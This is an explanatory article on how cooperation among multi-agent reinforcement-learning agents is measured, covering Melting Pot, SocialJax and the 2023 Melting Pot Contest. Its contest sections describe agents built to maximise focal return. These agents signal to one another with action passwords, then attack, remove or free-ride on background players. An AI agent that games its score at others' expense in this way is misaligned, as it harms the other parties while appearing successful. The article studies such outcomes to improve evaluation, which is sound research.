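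Suppose two players earn 10 and 2 under one arrangement, and 5 and 6 under another. The first arrangement has the higher total, 12 against 11. Doubling the scale of the second player's rewards changes the returns to 10 and 4 under the first arrangement and 5 and 12 under the second. The second arrangement now has the higher total, 17 against 14, although nothing in the game has changed. A plain geometric mean favours the second arrangement on either scale, because doubling one player's returns multiplies both arrangements' scores by the same factor. The factors are no longer exactly equal once researchers add a constant to the returns, as they have to do when some are negative.

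If the different scales reflect real differences in how much players value something, maximizing the total favors giving more to those who value it most. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* includes a version of Clean Up in which two of the five agents value an apple at 2 points instead of 1. If such a group had 1,000 apples, an equal split would yield a total of 1,400 points, and giving all the apples to those two agents would yield 2,000. None of the trained groups shifted apples towards the two agents, who ate about as many as the others and ended up with about twice the return.

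### Who produced the gain?

Collective return also doesn't show which agents' behaviour produced it. Individual returns don't show this either, because in Clean Up the agents that eat the apples get the reward that cleaning makes possible. An agent with a return of zero may have done most of the cleaning, as in the group that collected 1,530 apples, or it may have done no work, like the Harvest agent that never learned to gather.

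Removing an agent and measuring the change in collective return can misstate that agent's contribution. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that in the Clean Up game of *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of several Melting Pot games, apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate. With exactly three cleaners, removing any one of them stops apple growth, so each appears responsible for the whole harvest. In the game Harvest, removing an agent can raise the total even if that agent was no greedier than the rest.

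Agents trained on the group's total reward face the same difficulty. An agent can't easily tell which part of the reward came from its own actions, and it can collect the reward while others do the work. Hughes and colleagues gave this as one reason for not training on the group's reward, though they used collective return to judge the results.

Guo and colleagues measured how much this matters by varying the weight that agents put on one another's rewards. At a weight of 0 each agent learned from its own reward only, and at a weight of 1 all agents shared a common reward. These are the average returns for four of their nine games:

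| Game | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 741 | 726 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 299 | 505 |

In Harvest: Open and Gift Refinement, where agents can pass tokens to others who then earn more from them, a common reward worked best. In Clean Up, a common reward produced little more than half the collective return that agents achieved when each counted another agent's point as half a point of its own. The standard deviation between training runs at that setting was 340, but the gap is larger. Guo and colleagues think that keeping some individual incentive helps agents learn which of their actions earn reward. If so, a low collective return doesn't show that agents give too little weight to the group's reward. The Clean Up agents with a common reward were trained on nothing else, but were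 worse at learning which actions would increase it.

Because returns don't fully capture behaviour, Guo and colleagues also went back to counting actions, as researchers had done in 2017. For example, they report how many river tiles agents clean in Clean Up and how much gold they mine together in Coop Mining. For the Harvest games, they count the apples left on the map. This count is a reasonable sign of restraint as long as the agents are eating, but some altruistic agents held back so much that the harvest suffered. In extreme cases, agents may eat no apples at all, which keeps the count high but gives the group a collective return of zero.

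## What did Melting Pot find by scoring only the agents under test?

The agents in those experiments played only with partners they had trained with. Melting Pot places the agents under test among strangers and scores only the agents under test. Leibo and colleagues used it to compare selfish agents, trained on their own reward, with prosocial agents, trained on the group's average reward. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower. Strangers usually got more reward when playing with prosocial agents than with selfish ones, but the main score does not include the strangers' rewards.

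### From training to a score

The first release, in 2021, had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Melting Pot 2.0, released in 2022, has more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios. Both use much the same procedure.

Developers first train a group of agents on a substrate. For their 2021 baselines, Leibo and colleagues trained one agent for each player slot, for a billion steps each. Developers can use almost any training method, and can even show the agents one another's rewards. During the test, the agents no longer receive that information and can't learn anything further.

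The evaluator then fills each focal seat with an agent drawn at random from the trained group. The draws are independent, so one agent may fill two seats while another fills none. This puts groups that depend on fixed roles at a disadvantage. If two of the seven agents trained in Clean Up do all the cleaning, the chance that a scenario with four focal seats includes neither of them is $(5/7)^4$, or about 26%. Leibo and colleagues penalise this specialisation deliberately because they want agents that can work out who should do what during the game.

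Background players fill the other seats. Most are neural networks that the designers trained with special rewards, such as a reward for cleaning the river. The designers can combine several trained behaviours using simple rules such as "clean only if others are cleaning". They check the results by watching 10 to 30 episodes.

This method even lets Melting Pot test for abilities that no agent has yet. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, a version of the apple game, the apples grow in rooms with two entrances. Two players have to guard a room together and rely on each other not to strip it bare. Existing agents rarely learned this, so the designers penalised their bots during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot then keeps to its own half and guards one entrance, which makes it a good partner for an agent that has learned to rely on a partner.

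After the episodes, the evaluator calculates the focal return, $\bar R_F$, averaged over episodes and over the random draws of players. Since games pay out on very different scales, the last step is to normalise the result within each scenario:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\bar R_F-\bar R_{\text{worst}}}{\bar R_{\text{best}}-\bar R_{\text{worst}}}$$

The worst agent in a scenario scores 0 and the best scores 1. An agent that moves at random is meant to mark the bottom of this scale. The top is meant to be marked by an exploiter, an agent trained on the test scenario itself, with the same background players, to maximise its own return.

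### Why the strangers' rewards don't count

Leibo and colleagues wanted a single, clear measure of how well agents cope with unfamiliar agents. Agents that meet only one another can adapt to one another's habits, which raises their training scores without making them any better at dealing with others. Agapiou and colleagues warn that researchers who don't test for this may wrongly conclude that they are making progress. Their other reason for not using collective return is that it is always zero in zero-sum games. That rules it out as the single score for the whole suite, but not as a score for the mixed-motive scenarios, which are the majority.

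Scoring by focal return also determines which behavior counts as correct. In one prisoner's dilemma scenario, a single focal agent joins seven players who always cooperate, and Leibo and colleagues write that a rational visitor's objective is to exploit them. In another, six focal agents meet two unconditional cooperators. The focal agents should defect on those two, but must first identify them to avoid defecting on one another. This is the in-group policy from the four-player example.

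### Selfish and prosocial versions of the same agents

Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms: A3C, a well-established method; V-MPO, then among the best for single agents; and OPRE, designed for games with several agents. They then trained each one again on the group's average reward instead of the agent's own, except in zero-sum games, where the average is always zero.

The table shows A3C's returns per focal player in the eight-player prisoner's dilemma. In this version, players walk around collecting "cooperate" or "defect" tokens, and their tokens determine how they play when they meet.

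| Situation | Trained on own reward | Trained on shared reward | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, all eight trained together | 7.1 | 20.0 | – |
| One visitor, seven unconditional cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 | 55.7 |
| One visitor, seven grim players | 32.9 | 9.1 | 36.8 |
| Six residents, two unconditional cooperators | 10.7 | 13.7 | 11.5 |
| Six residents, two defectors | 7.4 | 6.3 | 7.8 |

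The prosocial agents earned almost three times as much as the selfish ones when each type played among themselves, but less than a third as much when each played as visitors. The ranking also reversed for V-MPO and OPRE.

Leibo and colleagues attribute such results partly to overfitting. Prosocial agents train in a group where everyone else is also learning to cooperate, so they get no practice with defectors, who can then exploit them in the test.

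Stag Hunt is one of the games the Melting Pot paper cites. Two players who both choose stag do best, but a player who chooses stag alone does badly, so hare is the safe choice. Prosocial OPRE agents earned 41.6 each in self-play, compared with 29.5 for selfish ones. But when placed among seven players who mostly chose hare, a prosocial visitor earned only 2.4, while a selfish visitor earned 26.4. The prosocial visitor should have switched to hare as well.

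Exploitation by defectors explains less of the result in the prisoner's dilemma. With two defectors present, prosocial residents earned only 1.1 points less than selfish ones. The large gaps appeared among players willing to cooperate, because a selfish visitor could take advantage of them. In those scenarios, an agent gets a lower focal return because it declines to exploit its hosts, rather than because it cannot cope with strangers.

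Even so, the prosocial A3C agent earned only 5.7 when visiting seven cooperators, compared with 20.0 in self-play, although a visitor that simply cooperated might be expected to earn about as much in both. Leibo and colleagues don't explain this particular drop. The bots may have been harder to trade with than familiar partners, and an agent rewarded for everyone's encounters may have too little reason to seek out its own.

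### Lazy agents

Leibo and colleagues' other explanation is that shared rewards make it harder for agents to learn which of their actions increase reward. Suppose eight agents have returns that vary independently between episodes, each with a standard deviation of 10, and one agent finds a way to earn 5 points more per episode. If it learns from its own reward, the improvement is half the standard deviation. If it learns from the group's average, the improvement is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 3.5, so the improvement is less than a fifth of the standard deviation. The agent would need about eight times as many episodes to detect it equally reliably.

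An agent in this position may become what researchers call a lazy agent, one that does little while its partners earn the reward. This need not be selfish, since the agent is still trying to maximise the group's reward. If its early attempts to help get in the way of a more competent partner, it may learn that doing nothing is best for the group.

Self-play helps to separate poor learning from poor handling of strangers. An agent that does well in self-play and badly in the scenarios has learned something that works only with familiar partners. If a prosocial agent does worse than a selfish one even in self-play, it has failed at the very thing it was trained for. The table gives V-MPO's returns per focal player, with simple averages over each game's test scenarios:

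| Game | Self-play, own reward | Self-play, shared reward | Scenarios, own reward | Scenarios, shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 7.3 | 18.6 | 17.3 | 8.1 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 16.3 | 65.7 | 16.1 | 19.0 |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | 99.4 | 26.1 | 89.8 | 15.7 |
| Territory: Open | 62.6 | 23.0 | 67.4 | 28.1 |
| Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles | 185.6 | 73.7 | 121.2 | 32.6 |

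In Metabolic Cycles, where players carry molecules around to keep two chains of reactions going, the prosocial agents did much worse than the selfish ones even when they played only with each other. The gap was even larger for OPRE, whose selfish version scored 237.9 and whose prosocial version scored 5.1. No defectors were present to exploit the prosocial agents, so their low scores must come from what they learned.

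The two Commons Harvest games show that selfish training doesn't always lead to overharvesting. In the open version, players can take apples anywhere, and selfish agents ruined the orchard, earning 16 each while agents moving at random earned 30. In the closed version, the apples grow in rooms that a single player can defend. A player that controls a room benefits from its own restraint, so its own reward is enough to teach it not to overharvest. Selfish V-MPO agents earned almost four times as much as prosocial ones in this version.

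These figures come from a single training run for each version of an algorithm in each game, so small differences may be due to luck. The main contrasts are large, though, and the other two algorithms' results generally match V-MPO's. The exception is Commons Harvest: Open, where all three prosocial versions did better in self-play but had mixed results among strangers. Each earned at least as much as its selfish counterpart with fourteen residents and two aggressive outsiders, but less with ten residents and six such outsiders.

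### Where prosocial training won

Clean Up was the clearest exception in 2021. The selfish agents never learned to keep the river clean and earned nothing in self-play. These are the returns per focal player for two of the algorithms:

| Situation | OPRE, own reward | OPRE, shared reward | V-MPO, own reward | V-MPO, shared reward | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, seven agents | 0 | 72.8 | 0 | 188.6 | – |
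| Three visitors, four altruists who clean | 330.6 | 290.7 | 280.5 | 354.5 | 722.6 |
| Four residents, three free riders | 0 | 18.7 | 0 | 28.4 | 0 |
| Six residents, one player who cleans if another does | 76.8 | 124.9 | 65.8 | 250.5 | 160.3 |

When the focal agents had to do the cleaning themselves, prosocial training led to higher scores than selfish training for all three algorithms. When altruistic background players cleaned for them, selfish OPRE agents scored higher than prosocial ones. The selfish agents could benefit from a public good that others maintained, even though they hadn't learned to maintain one themselves.

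Prosocial agents again did worse overall in Melting Pot 2.0, where Agapiou and colleagues trained each algorithm three times on each substrate, but there were more exceptions this time. Prosocial agents did best in Clean Up, the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt, and the open and partnership versions of Commons Harvest.

Two of these results contradict the first release, in which selfish agents had the higher average focal return in both the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt. The cause is hard to identify because the designers had added new versions of games, written new scenarios, and retuned the algorithms. The ranking of the three algorithms also changed. V-MPO came first and A3C last in 2021, but A3C, by then renamed ACB, came first in 2.0. Agapiou and colleagues think this is mainly because they gave it a component for rescaling rewards that only V-MPO had before. They present their results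 as a rough indication of what off-the-shelf methods can do, not as a final verdict on any of them.

The overall finding is therefore fairly robust, but results for particular games are less so. Leibo and colleagues concluded that, to do well across the suite, an agent would have to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation. No version of their agents did this reliably.

### What if everyone behaved like that?

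The first release also included a universalization test for every substrate except the four zero-sum games, in which copies of one trained agent fill every seat. With no background agents present, focal return ranks agents as collective return does, and cooperation raises the score. In the prisoner's dilemma, copies of a prosocial OPRE agent earned 21.9 each, compared with 6.9 for copies of a selfish one.

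The test also shows when a group relies on a division of labour. In Metabolic Cycles, selfish OPRE agents earned 237.9 each in self-play and between 139 and 178 in the scenarios with strangers, but copies of a single agent earned 1.5. The agents had evidently specialised in different parts of the work, and a team of identical specialists couldn't keep both chains of reactions going.

A low score can thus have opposite causes. In Clean Up, seven free riders get nothing because nobody cleans the river, and seven dedicated cleaners get little because nobody picks the apples. The prosocial V-MPO agents fell from 188.6 in self-play to 13.5 in this test. An agent that fails the test relies on somebody else behaving differently, but it may not be taking advantage of them, since a full-time cleaner is useful to a mixed group.

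Developers could easily include this test in training because it needs no background players. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat it as a diagnostic for failures rather than a test of generalisation.

### How the strangers fared

Leibo and colleagues also scored their agents by background return, a secondary measure. On average, background players earned more when they played with the prosocial version of an agent than with the selfish version, although prosocial training lowered the main score, focal return.

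The exceptions were the Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking games, where players have to carry out a sequence of tasks together and the prosocial agents had never learned how. An agent without this skill can't help the other players, even if it was trained to value everybody's reward, so background return measures competence as well as concern for others.

Melting Pot also measured how evenly returns were distributed among the background players. It used Perolat and colleagues' equality score but treated negative returns as zero, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. Two players with returns of 60 and −50 would score −4.5 under the original formula and 0.5 under this one. The drawback is that a player who loses 50 points counts the same as one who earns nothing.

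Prosocial agents usually did not reduce equality among the background players. In Chicken, however, they greatly increased the background players' average return but made its distribution slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the prosocial agents gave the background players more doves to exploit, but not enough for everybody to find one. An evaluator who looked only at equality would have preferred the selfish agents, even though the background players' average return was much lower with them.

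These comparisons cover only part of the suite. Leibo and colleagues left out zero-sum games, where any gain for the focal players is a loss for the others. They also left out scenarios in which focal players outnumbered background players, because there were too few background players to measure. The results therefore show more about how agents behave as newcomers in the minority, or in equal numbers, than about how an established majority treats a few newcomers.

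### When the best possible agent isn't the best

Exploiters are trained on the test scenarios, which gives them a large advantage over the other agents. Leibo and colleagues expected exploiters to score highest, but in some social dilemmas they didn't.

This is because each exploiter maximises its own return, and many scenarios have several focal seats. With four exploiters and three free riders in Clean Up, each exploiter has an incentive to leave the cleaning to the other three exploiters, which is the dilemma the scenario was meant to test. All four exploiters earned nothing, while the prosocial V-MPO agents earned 28.4 each. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share rewards with one another might provide a better upper bound.

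A normalised score of 1 means only that no other agent in the comparison did better. In Commons Harvest: Open with two aggressive outsiders, the random agents earned 10.1 each, the exploiters 16.1 and the prosocial V-MPO agents 24.5, so the prosocial agents score 1 and the exploiters 0.42. The prosocial V-MPO agents also score 1 in the Clean Up scenario with free riders, although their return there was less than a sixth of what they earned in self-play.

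The bottom of the scale can be misleading too. In Coins, players can pick up coins that take points from the other player, and the random agent did so badly that every other agent looked good by comparison. Suppose a random agent earns −100 and the best agent earns 10. An agent that earns nothing then gets a score of 0.91. Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate in Coins, despite their high scores.

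Another problem was that agents could earn reward in Collaborative Cooking without helping to cook. In the 2021 version where a counter divides the kitchen, every trained agent earned zero in self-play. When a single visitor joined three competent bots, the same agents earned between 125 and 212, because the bots did the cooking and the visitor shared the reward. A visitor that moved at random earned 199, a normalised score of about 0.5. In Melting Pot 2.0, the random agent beat all the others in a scenario of this kind, because it stayed out of the bots' way while the trained agents interfered.

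Agapiou and colleagues list over a dozen scenarios where the exploiter did no better than a random agent, and warn that scores there look artificially high. Raw returns avoid this problem, but it makes no sense to average them across games that reward different things, such as apples and molecules. Any single ranking across Melting Pot therefore depends on the chosen scale. Organisers of a public contest in 2023 faced the same difficulty.

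### Later work on the same games

Guo and colleagues report that training on Melting Pot can take more than 1,000 processors and that the code for its baseline agents is not public. SocialJax, their faster version of several of the games, can run a billion steps of Coins in under 3 hours, compared with about 150 hours for a common Melting Pot setup.

One experiment mixed agents trained on a common reward with agents trained on their individual rewards. In Harvest: Open, a single selfish agent was enough to severely reduce the others' returns. The cooperative agents had learned to leave plenty of apples in each patch, but the selfish agent took the last ones, so the patch never grew back. The cooperative agents then held back even more. This supports Leibo and colleagues' argument that agents trained only among cooperators can be exploited.

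Other researchers have looked for a middle way between selfish and prosocial training. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each agent keep a share $s$ of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the other players:

$$R_i'=sR_i+\frac{1-s}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

At $s=1$ an agent is selfish, and at $s=1/N$ all agents have the same reward. The researchers started with agents that had learned to act selfishly, then gradually lowered $s$ to find the highest value at which the group did as well as possible.

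In Commons Harvest with seven agents, collective return jumped from 295 at $s=0.33$ to 540 at $s=0.29$, where an agent values another's apple at 40% of its own. In Clean Up, the best value of $s$ was 0.25, where another's apple counts half as much as one's own, the same weight that worked best in Guo and colleagues' version of the game. Agents still had to give substantial weight to one another's rewards, but they didn't need to share rewards fully. Willis and colleagues think keeping some self-interest may make it easier to assign credit and avoid lazy agents.

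The results of Willis and colleagues also suggest that lazy agents can benefit a group. A single agent in Commons Harvest collected more apples than seven agents did together, even when the seven shared all their rewards. They point out that everyone would have been better off if six of the seven had stood in an empty corner and left the harvest to one competent agent. In a recorded game of Clean Up, one agent cleaned full-time, ate no apples and received a share of the others' rewards. This works well in a fixed team, but Melting Pot draws agents at random, so it might leave such a cleaner out or select it several times.

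The same study found that Externality Mushrooms doesn't meet its definition of a social dilemma. A red mushroom gives the eater the most points immediately, but eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. Even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green mushrooms, because the other players will then eat more green ones too and share the points. Agents that began training alone and gained partners one at a time learned this, while agents trained in the full group from the start didn't and ate almost nothing but red mushrooms. A low score in this game may come from short-sighted learning rather than selfishness.

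None of this training prepares agents to meet a defector. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with opponent shaping, in which an agent considers how its actions will influence what others learn to do. The resulting agents become more likely to choose mutually beneficial actions when their past interaction with the other player has gone well. The paper reports the best results to date on both cooperation and resistance to exploitation across a range of social dilemmas. This approach is closer to the conditional cooperation that Melting Pot calls for than either purely selfish or purely prosocial training.

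The 2026 benchmark *Molten Pot* tests whether agents can learn to deal with others from recorded games alone. This matters where practising on real people would be costly or dangerous. The benchmark uses five Melting Pot substrates, 47 scenarios and about a terabyte of recordings, and has three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, an agent learns from one scenario and faces the same background players again. In the next, it learns from all of a substrate's scenarios together and must handle different kinds of partners without being told which kind it has met. In the hardest, the test scenarios differ from the training scenarios in a particular social respect.

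One such difference is how much cooperation a partner requires before it joins in. Some of the Clean Up bots in Melting Pot 2.0 start cleaning when two other players are cleaning, and others wait for three. An agent that had learned from recordings of the first kind might expect help once two players were cleaning, but the second kind would not join until a third did.

All four learning algorithms tested in *Molten Pot* had clear limitations. They can achieve high returns but often fail when the social dynamics change, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), a notice for a talk by Claude Formanek. Formanek calls this the "social robustness gap". High returns against familiar background players are therefore poor evidence of how an agent will do with other players, even if the agent did not train with the familiar ones.

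Language models have a similar problem with unfamiliar partners. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tests five agents in versions of Clean Up and the orchard game, first as copies of one model and then as five different models. In Clean Up, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river in the mixed group and did a growing share of the work, and the group collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own. In the orchard, a team of Claude agents preserved the apples far longer than the other teams. That advantage disappeared in the mixed group, where one restrained agent couldn't stop the other four models from stripping the trees as fast as they did in their own teams.

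## What did entrants build when a contest rewarded focal return?

Melting Pot tested general-purpose learning algorithms that its researchers had little reason to tailor to the score. A public contest in the autumn of 2023 gave outsiders a reason to do so. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes its design and results. The contest was part of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and offered $10,000 in prizes. It attracted more than 600 people in over 100 teams, and the organisers ranked the teams by the focal return of their agents.

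### Four games and three rounds

Teams had to submit agents for four substrates, including the eight-player prisoner's dilemma, Clean Up and Allelopathic Harvest. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players plant and eat berries of three colours. The more berries there are of one colour, the faster that colour ripens, so the group gains by settling on a single colour, but the players prefer different ones.

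In the fourth, Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and claim walls by painting them. Each claimed wall gives its owner reward at a rate of 0.01 per step. Players also have a beam that destroys a wall after two hits. Two hits on a player remove that player for the rest of the game, and others can then claim the victim's walls.

The contest had three rounds:

| Round | Teams | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams above the best baseline |
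|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 73 | 22 public | 4 | 8 |
| Practice | 23 | 12 of the held-out scenarios | 20 | 8 |
| Final | 23 | all 51 held-out scenarios | 80 | 8 |

In the development round, teams could study the background players' code and submit agents twice a day. In the practice round they saw only their scores, but could still revise their agents for ten days. The 12 practice scenarios came from the final 51, so teams had already received feedback on almost a quarter of the final test. Each team then chose up to three submissions, and its best one counted. (Eight weaker submissions played only 20 episodes per scenario in the final.)

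AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, published the scoring rule. The organisers normalised focal return against the Melting Pot 2.0 baselines, so entrants could score below 0 or above 1. They averaged the scenario scores within each substrate and then averaged the results across the four substrates.

AIcrowd corrected this scale during the contest. It had been using the random agent as 0 and the exploiter as 1, although these aren't always the worst and best baselines. In AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update*, the organisers said they expected no significant change in the ranking. But the ranking could have changed significantly, because rescaling only some scenarios changes how much each one counts in the average.

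### Welfare in the definition but not in the score

The organisers' working definition of cooperative intelligence was an agent's ability to achieve its goals while also promoting social welfare, across many environments and with many kinds of partner. For simplicity, they defined social welfare as collective return rather than an alternative such as Nash welfare.

The score, however, was the average focal return over the test scenarios. If $P$ is the distribution of scenarios $S$, then

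$$\mathrm{CI}=\mathbb{E}_{S\sim P}\big[\bar R_F(S)\big]$$

This formula doesn't include social welfare. The organisers accounted for it only by limiting the contest to scenarios where an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare.

That ensures agents can do reasonably well by cooperating, but not that cooperating scores highest. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, went further and said that agents must cooperate to get a high per-capita return. This doesn't follow. In the four-player prisoner's dilemma, when the background players cooperate, focal players can do well by cooperating with everyone, but they do better by cooperating only with each other.

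Some of the public scenarios left the same kind of gap. In one, two focal players visit five Clean Up bots that clean only when enough others are cleaning. Agapiou and colleagues note that once cleaning starts, the bots keep one another going and the visitors can safely free-ride. In a Territory scenario, the background players do nothing. Agapiou and colleagues write of the equivalent scenario on another Territory map that a rational agent would claim a very large share of the walls, or all of them if it had first removed the other players. Removing an idle player doesn't lower that player's score, since it would have earned nothing anyway, but an agent built to do well here may also remove active players.

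The organisers, Trivedi and colleagues, wrote on the contest's conference page that an overarching goal was to find out what their definition would lead people to build.

### What the teams built

The winning team, Marlshmallows, submitted agents that followed hand-written rules for each substrate and used no learning. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes these rules and those of other leading teams.

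The contest let agents communicate only through visible actions, so the Marlshmallows agents used actions as a password. At the start of Territory, each agent followed a fixed sequence of turning around and firing its claiming beam, which paints walls from a distance. If a neighbour didn't do the same, the agent treated it as a background player. Later, whenever two players saw each other for the first time, they had to fire the claiming beam again to identify themselves. Marlshmallows agents used this beam only as a signal, and each had eight other players to meet, so anyone seen firing it more than eight times had to be an outsider.

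The agents then took unclaimed walls and outsiders' walls. From step 70 they broke into other areas. They attacked any outsider they could reach, stayed out of its line of fire and used the delay between its shots.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the winning rules were much cruder. Agents preferred red tokens, which stand for defection, and played against the nearest available player, whether focal or not, so they often defected against one another too, unlike agents with the in-group policy. Another team, MeltingTeam, wrote that the ideal strategy was to cooperate with focal players and defect against background players, but it found the two hard to distinguish using the game's images. Instead, it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone, because this generally gave a higher focal return than always defecting.

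These are the approaches of five leading teams in the two games:

| Team | Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Territory: Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows | Hand-written rules | Prefers to defect | Identifies outsiders and attacks them |
| rookie | Learning plus hand-set rules | Makes each agent a fixed cooperator or defector | Identifies outsiders and takes their territory |
| Tess-v1 | Learning with extra rewards | Rewards cooperative encounters | Rewards claiming walls and removing players |
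| monkey_king | Hand-written rules | Cooperates until others defect repeatedly | Defends its own room, then invades others |
| MeltingTeam | Learning with extra rewards | Rewards only mutual cooperation | Rewards claiming walls and hitting players |

In Territory, all five teams either programmed their agents to attack or rewarded them for it. The rookie team said that players should be extremely aggressive there because removed players never return. A single team could build a cooperative agent for one game and an aggressive one for another. Tess-v1, for example, gave its agents 30 points for a cooperative encounter in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Territory it gave them 1 point for removing a player and 0.75 for capturing a wall.

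In Territory, monkey_king's hand-written rules made its agents more aggressive over time. For the first 35 steps, the agents painted only their own rooms. They then kept watch, retaliating if someone painted over their walls and shooting anyone who broke in. From step 100 they took unclaimed walls next door, and from step 200 they invaded the room above if most of its walls were unclaimed.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration* (Qin, Deng and Deng, 2024) describes the agents built by the rookie team, which finished second. They learned from a shared reward and followed some rules set by hand. In Territory, each agent began by painting only the middle wall on each side of its room, so that focal agents could recognise one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors couldn't start an encounter, which kept them from defecting on one another. The team said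 it wanted its agents to cooperate with focal players and to cooperate only weakly with background players, or even defect on them.

### How the background players fared

After the contest, Trivedi and colleagues looked at background return and watched videos of the top 12 submissions. Teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low returns, although these teams had entered agents meant to show cooperative intelligence. The problem was worst with hand-written policies.

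In one Territory episode, two focal agents worked together to remove the only background player and then shared the territory. Trivedi and colleagues call this antisocial, but the organisers' measure of social welfare might hardly have changed. Suppose three players each hold ten walls for 1,000 steps. At 0.01 points per wall per step, each earns 100 points. If two of them remove the third at the start and take five of its walls each, they earn 150 each and the third earns nothing, so the total is still 300.

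| | Focal return | Background return | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three share the walls | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Two remove the third | 150 | 0 | 300 |

In a real game the total would probably fall a little, because players destroy walls to get into one another's rooms. But a ranking by collective return could still have failed to reflect most of the harm. The lowest return and Nash welfare, by contrast, both drop from 100 to zero.

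The appendix describes a more ambiguous case from Clean Up, in which the background players start cleaning the river if a focal player does. The focal agents first formed lines to recognise one another, then got the background players to start cleaning, and after that only ate apples.

Trivedi and colleagues don't consider this outcome necessarily antisocial. The background players may well be better off than if the focal agents had never started cleaning. But the focal agents left them to do the work, and everyone taking turns might have been even better for the background players. Whether the behaviour counts as cooperative depends on the alternative used for comparison.

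Entrants couldn't easily see how their rivals' agents behaved during the contest, because AIcrowd had stopped showing sample videos on the leaderboard so that teams wouldn't reveal their strategies. The leaderboard still showed how well each team's agents were doing.

### What the organisers would do differently

Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and hadn't allowed for people writing policies by hand. They concluded that hand-written policies overfit to focal return more than learned ones. But the rookie team combined learning with hand-set recognition rules, and MeltingTeam would have liked its learning agents to favour insiders, but the agents couldn't identify them. All entrants had the same incentive to exploit the difference, though it was easier to do so by writing rules.

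Writing agents by hand also suited the contest because the games had fairly simple rules and teams could watch their agents, find a weakness and fix it. Trivedi and colleagues think trained agents might have had the advantage in games with more complicated rules.

The organisers also regretted averaging scores across substrates, because the top two teams did very well in a few substrates and badly in others. For example, a team with scores of 2.2, 2.0, 0.4 and 0.2 averages 1.2 and beats a team that scores 1.1 in all four. Ranking teams separately on each substrate would have prevented a few very high scores from making up for low ones in this way.

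Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the top teams overfitted to particular substrates, and that the final scenarios were more similar to the public ones than intended. Qin and colleagues, the runner-up team, also report that their image-processing system had mixed up red and blue, which they discovered only on the last day. Their agents therefore did poorly in Allelopathic Harvest, where colours matter a great deal.

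The organisers also concluded that they should have used several measures of social welfare, which would have done more to discourage antisocial behaviour. They suggest that future contests add background return, which Leibo and colleagues proposed as a secondary measure in 2021. They planned to apply these lessons in a successor contest with language-model agents.

Trivedi and colleagues also checked whether a few extreme episodes had decided the ranking. They discarded the highest and lowest quarter of episodes and averaged the rest (the interquartile mean). The teams' scores were much closer together, but their order stayed the same, so unusually good or bad episodes don't explain who won. Because the check still used focal return, it couldn't show whether the best-scoring teams were also the most cooperative.

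### Inferring abilities from the results

A single average also doesn't show what an agent is good at. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares such an average to a high jumper's 85% success rate, which doesn't mean much without the heights of the bars. It would be more useful to know that the athlete can clear two metres.

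*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) introduced measurement layouts, a method for estimating abilities in this way. Researchers label each task with the demands it makes, then fit a statistical model that relates an agent's results to these demands and the agent's unknown abilities. If an agent does well on most tasks but badly whenever a particular demand is present, researchers can infer from the model that it probably lacks the corresponding ability.

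Tešić and colleagues applied this method to 26 submissions from the contest's final round. The organisers had marked each of 16 possible demands as present or absent in every scenario. Tešić and colleagues kept seven that were associated with lower scores: reciprocity, convention following, forgiveness, teaching, time pressure, being a visitor, and being prosocial towards newcomers.

For each submission, the model estimates an ability $\theta_j$ for each demand $j$, and a base chance $\rho$ that applies when a demand is absent. If $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when scenario $i$ has demand $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the expected score $\Lambda_i$ is

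$$\lambda_{ij}=(1-\delta_{ij})\rho+\delta_{ij}\theta_j, \qquad \Lambda_i=\prod_{j=1}^{7}\lambda_{ij}$$

Each demand contributes one factor, $\theta_j$ if it is present and $\rho$ if it is absent. Because the model multiplies the factors, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another. Observed scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, vary around $\Lambda_i$.

The best-scoring submission came from the top team. Its estimated reciprocity was 0.42 and its base chance 0.84. One of team 4's submissions had almost the same base chance, 0.81, but a reciprocity of 0.82. With the average estimates for these two submissions, the formula gives the following expected scores:

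| Demand present in the scenario | Top team | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the seven | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Reciprocity only | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Convention following only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Visitor only | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The top team's agents do better when a scenario makes no demands, but their expected score halves when it requires reciprocity. They do best as visitors, which isn't necessarily a sign of cooperation, since a visitor can sometimes benefit from its hosts' work without contributing.

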